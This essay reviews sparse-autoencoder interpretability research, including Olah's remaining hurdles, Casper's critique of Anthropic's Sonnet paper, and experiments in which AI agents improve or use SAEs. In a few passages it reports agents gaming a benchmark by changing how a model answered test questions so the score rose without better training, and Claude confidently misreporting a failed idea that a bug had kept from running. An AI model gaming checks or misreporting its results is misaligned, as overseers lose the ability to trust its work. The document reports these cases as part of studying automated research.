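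The statement was a good forecast of the next eight months. The Sonnet dictionaries used largely the same method as the one-layer dictionaries, and much of the work was software. Yet Templeton and colleagues ended the Sonnet paper by asking for far more efficient algorithms, because finding every feature would take so much compute.

The two statements are consistent. Anthropic had called engineering the *next* obstacle, and once the team got past it, the cost of finding a complete set of features became the next one.

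### Olah's five hurdles

In Anthropic's July 2024 notes, Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the most important open problem. He might have ranked understanding the model as a whole second and superposition in attention layers a distant third. After the progress on superposition, he listed five remaining hurdles. One can ask what more computing power would do for each, although Olah doesn't sort them into engineering and science.

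| Hurdle | The problem | What more compute would do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing features | Dictionaries contain only some of what a model represents | Find more features, at a steeply rising cost |
| Cross-layer superposition | A model may spread one feature over several layers | Pay for dictionaries that span layers |
| Attention superposition | A model may spread one attention feature over several attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer | Little, until researchers know which units to look for |
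| Interference weights | Superposition creates connections between unrelated features | Little, and larger dictionaries add more connections |
| Zooming out | A list of millions of parts doesn't explain the whole | Little by itself, though it could pay for automated analysis |

Missing features are the obstacle closest to a pure compute problem. The largest Sonnet dictionary had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also contains information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features. If compute grows with the square of the number of latents, finding a hundred times as many features would take 10,000 times as much compute.

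Olah called these rare features "dark matter", a term astronomers used for matter they could detect only by its effects. Most of a model's features might be this rare, including some that each store one memorised passage. He thought dictionary learning might become orders of magnitude more efficient, but he was very unsure. Without a breakthrough, researchers might have to study the rarest features indirectly.

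To address cross-layer superposition, researchers first had to design dictionaries that span layers. After that, the main difficulty was the number of weights and the compute they required.

Interference weights are harder to solve with more resources, because nobody knows in advance which connections in a real model are useful. The pentagon network of 2022 only has to copy each of five features to its own output, which takes five connections. But its weights contain 25, because the feature directions overlap. The other 20 have strengths of 0.31 or −0.81 and do nothing useful.

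Two layers with 11.7 million live latents each would have about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ possible connections. On a single token, fewer than 300 latents are active in each layer, so at most 90,000 of those connections matter. Attribution graphs rely on this reduction by explaining the model's behaviour on one text at a time. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write that they studied such graphs mainly to avoid interference weights. They consider these weights a central issue for explaining a model's behaviour in general.

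Researchers were also still revising the definition of a feature, which more compute would not settle. In the July notes, Olah acknowledges that *Toy Models* had treated two claims as one: that each feature is a single direction, and that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. He thinks the second matters much more. Researchers could adapt most existing methods if some features turned out to be curves or surfaces, but if features don't add and scale, "it's back to the drawing board".

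Olah was nonetheless optimistic, because researchers could work on the new obstacles in parallel, whereas superposition had blocked nearly all later work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review by Lee Sharkey and many co-authors, also does not single out engineering or science as the main obstacle. It calls for conceptual and practical improvements to the field's methods, and for more thought about how to apply them to particular goals.

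### The dispute over novelty

Some outside readers thought the Sonnet paper contained little that was new. The reader who had objected to the names of its latents saw few innovations and mostly existing techniques applied to a larger model. This reader considered it good news that scaling had worked, but thought all the old problems remained.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, had more specific complaints. On 5 May 2024 he published ten predictions of what Anthropic's next SAE paper would do, each with a probability. When the Sonnet paper appeared later that month, he judged that it had done three of the ten. It found latents related to safety, which he counted as a proof of concept for a useful task, but it did not find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as competing methods could.

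Casper gave the paper $1-p$ points for each thing it did and $-p$ for each thing it didn't do, where $p$ was his probability. With three successes, the total is:

$$3 - \sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i = -0.74$$

His probabilities added up to 3.74 expected successes, and the actual count fell short by less than one. He was disappointed more by which items were missing, because he thought Anthropic kept publishing selected demonstrations and avoiding comparisons with other methods. He had begun to worry that a wish to appear safe explained this research better than practical safety work did.

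One reader asked whether the steering experiments counted as a practical task. Casper replied that a better test would start from a fixed list of changes to make to a model, use an SAE to make them, and compare the results with those of other editing methods. He accepted that a fair comparison would be hard, because an SAE needs so much compute before anyone can use it.

The main reply to the critics is that scaling was an open question. The Sonnet paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread cites "a major concern" that the method might not scale feasibly to the best models. A reader of Casper's post noted that larger models might have caused new training problems, or might have been easier because they have more room and need less superposition. Outsiders could run many of the experiments Casper wanted, but not the scaling experiment. Another reader compared large SAEs to the Human Genome Project,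 which was also too expensive for individual groups.

Both sides can be right, because a paper can answer an important question without introducing a new technique. Casper praised the paper's experiments, but his request for baselines now looks justified, since simpler methods usually outperformed sparse autoencoders in such comparisons in 2025.

### What a score can guide

If the remaining obstacle is engineering, AI systems might be able to take over much of the work. Part of SAE research seems to suit them. In April 2024 Anthropic's team mostly kept changes that consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%, and an agent can follow that rule by proposing a change, training an SAE and checking the loss.

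The team made other decisions against the metrics or without a relevant metric. An agent judging only by sparsity and recovered loss would have kept the tanh penalty of February 2024, but the team dropped it because its latents were harder to interpret. The team gave up on sparse architectures because of a theoretical argument, and no benchmark would have shown that it should stop.

Choosing what to measure is a similar problem. The Sonnet paper mainly checked specificity, which is how often a concept is present when its latent fires. In July 2024 Anthropic's researchers also tried to measure sensitivity, which is how often the latent fires when the concept is present. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet look for each of four concepts in 160,000 short passages. References to the Golden Gate Bridge were too rare to give enough data. For the other three concepts, the results suggested that several latents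 share a broad topic, so the name of a single latent can be broader than what it detects.

### Claude on an artificial benchmark

In March 2026 David Chanin, the co-creator of *SynthSAEBench*, tested how far an agent could get with a clear score. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026) describes how he gave Claude Opus 4.6 the benchmark and a file of instructions and ran it in a loop. In each round Claude came up with an idea, wrote the code, trained SAEs and reported the results. Training one SAE took about 20 minutes on a single GPU.

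Overnight, Claude raised the F1 score from 0.88 to 0.95. With occasional suggestions from Chanin, Claude raised it to 0.97 within another day, about the same as classifiers trained on the true labels. The average similarity between learned and true directions rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Chanin estimated that 4,096 latents could reach only about 0.87 on that measure, even with a perfect encoder.

| Change | Origin |
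|---|---|
| Start with more active latents and reduce the number during training | An option in Chanin's code, which Claude tried unprompted |
| Block most gradients between the nested Matryoshka dictionaries | An option in the code, which Chanin hinted at |
| Add a refinement step to the encoder | Claude, from a 2010 paper |
| Give more weight to badly reconstructed inputs | Claude, from a paper on rare concepts |
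| Order latents by how often they fire before nesting them | Chanin's idea, which Claude implemented |

The first change resembles the schedule that Makhzani and Frey used in 2013. The refinement step, which impressed Chanin most, adapts LISTA, a method that trains a network to imitate a classical search for sparse codes. Chanin had not heard of LISTA.

The example with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8) shows how the refinement works. Features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, so the activation is (0.4, −0.8), and the encoder keeps the two largest latents:

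1. The encoder gives the latents values of 0.4, −0.8 and 0.4, and keeps the first and third.
2. The decoder rebuilds (0.16, −0.32), which leaves an error of (0.24, −0.48).
3. The encoder processes this error and gets 0.24, −0.48 and 0.24.
4. Claude's version adds 0.3 times these values to the original ones, which raises latents 1 and 3 to 0.472, and then selects the two largest again.

The squared error falls from 0.29 to 0.22, and both latents move closer to their true strength of 1. More steps would reduce the error further. But when Chanin and Claude tried more than three steps, the SAE tracked the true features less well, even though it explained more of the variance.

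In one round, a bug kept Claude's code from testing the idea, and Claude confidently reported that the idea had failed. It found the bug only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running. It also tended to build on its first successes, and Chanin had to push it towards different ideas.

An agent that tries many changes will also pick up some lucky results. If 50 changes have no effect, but random variation between training runs has a standard deviation of 0.01, the best will still look about 0.02 better than the starting point. A commenter on the post had seen this happen in automated research on probes, and Chanin agreed that his study probably contained some of it too. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 0.88 to 0.97, but it could explain the smallest improvements.

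It is unclear whether the changes help on language models. The refinement step seemed to fail there at its original strength, and at lower strengths Chanin couldn't separate its effect from noise. Testing one design change properly can cost more than $1,000 in compute because the available measures are noisy. Chanin suspects Claude fitted its improvements too closely to one artificial model.

Another researcher had set Claude agents the same task and reported an F1 of 0.989 in the comments. After training, their method checks each active latent and switches it off if doing so wouldn't worsen the reconstruction. It switched off about a third of the active latents. That researcher had not tested the method on a language model either.

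### Agents on language-model SAEs

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, ran a larger experiment on real activations. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) gave agents five research tasks, one of which was to improve a TopK SAE for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The agents had to improve reconstruction at a fixed sparsity while preserving the language model's behaviour and keeping the latents in use. The team tried 14 combinations of AI model and agent software, giving each 20 rounds of up to an hour on two GPUs. One agent stated a hypothesis and the checks the hypothesis had to pass, and a second ran the experiment.

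The paper describes the SAE run whose write-up an AI reviewer scored highest. In that run, Claude Opus 5 replaced the single encoding step with two rounds that search the remaining error for further latents, followed by four learned refinement steps. Reconstruction error on unseen data was 28.8–53.8% lower than with matched TopK and BatchTopK SAEs.

Fitting the SAE took about 40 times as long. As a rough comparison, OpenAI's compute law for GPT-4 predicts that increasing compute 40-fold from one millionth of GPT-4's would reduce the error by about 18%. The agent's gain looks larger than extra training alone would give, although the two experiments used different models and measures.

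One measure of how selectively the latents affect classifiers got worse, and Lange and colleagues don't claim that the latents became more interpretable. This kind of measure is noisy, so the drop by itself is weak evidence of harm. But the Matching Pursuit SAEs in *SynthSAEBench* showed a similar pattern, improving reconstruction but not recovery. Claude may have rediscovered a way to improve the score that human researchers already had reason to distrust.

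Agents can also change the test. Lange and colleagues asked agents to improve the training of a mathematical language model. In two of three runs with one agent set-up, the agents changed how the model answered test questions, so that it gave several answers and took a majority vote. This raised the score without improving the training. The automatic checks missed the change because they had no rule against it, and the researchers found it by reading the programs.

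A more encouraging case in the same paper involved retrieving facts from long documents. An agent found that redesigning the network and adding training objectives barely helped. It concluded that the main problem was choosing which part of the document to use, and accuracy rose from about 52% to 98%. The agent went beyond adjusting settings by replacing one explanation with another, although people had already chosen the task and how to score it.

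Most of these improvements combine existing techniques. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents* found the same in experiments on training recipes, where its agents produced nothing as structurally new as the original transformer. Combining existing techniques would still cover a good deal of SAE research. TopK was 11 years old when OpenAI applied it to GPT-4, and an agent that has read the old literature is well placed to make similar connections.

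### Agents that use dictionaries

Interpreting a finished dictionary is a different skill from training one. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten AI agents to find the best latent for each of 20 concepts among the 131,072 latents in a Gemma 2 9B dictionary. To find the latent for Portuguese, for example, an agent could write Portuguese sentences and English sentences about Portugal, then compare which latents fired. The score averages three measures and uses latents chosen by human experts as the reference.

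| Measure | Best agent | Expert choice |
|---|---|---|
| Prominence on relevant text | 75.35 | 100 |
| Telling relevant text from other text | 92.91 | 98.92 |
| Steering the model towards the concept | 31.47 | 57.75 |
| Overall | 65.82 | 85.56 |

A different agent scored best on each measure, and Kimi K3 scored best overall. Tan and colleagues found that agents designed useful comparisons but often misread the results, much as Claude had in Chanin's experiment.

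The steering gap probably makes the agents look weaker than they are. They could measure which latents fired, but they couldn't test steering with a latent before submitting it, and some of the expert choices came from public steering presets. The small gap in telling texts apart is better evidence of what agents can do when they have the right tool.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work, and Claude worked under human supervision. The figure covers the whole company and doesn't show how much interpretability research Claude led. It is also a poor guide to which decisions mattered, because a hundred routine training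 runs could count for more than one decision to abandon an approach.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities and risks, gives an outside view in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

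A smaller experiment tested research judgement more directly. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is a good reason not to assume that agents will remain limited to lowering a loss. But choosing the next experiment within a project is a smaller decision than ending the project, which a research team may face only once in several years.
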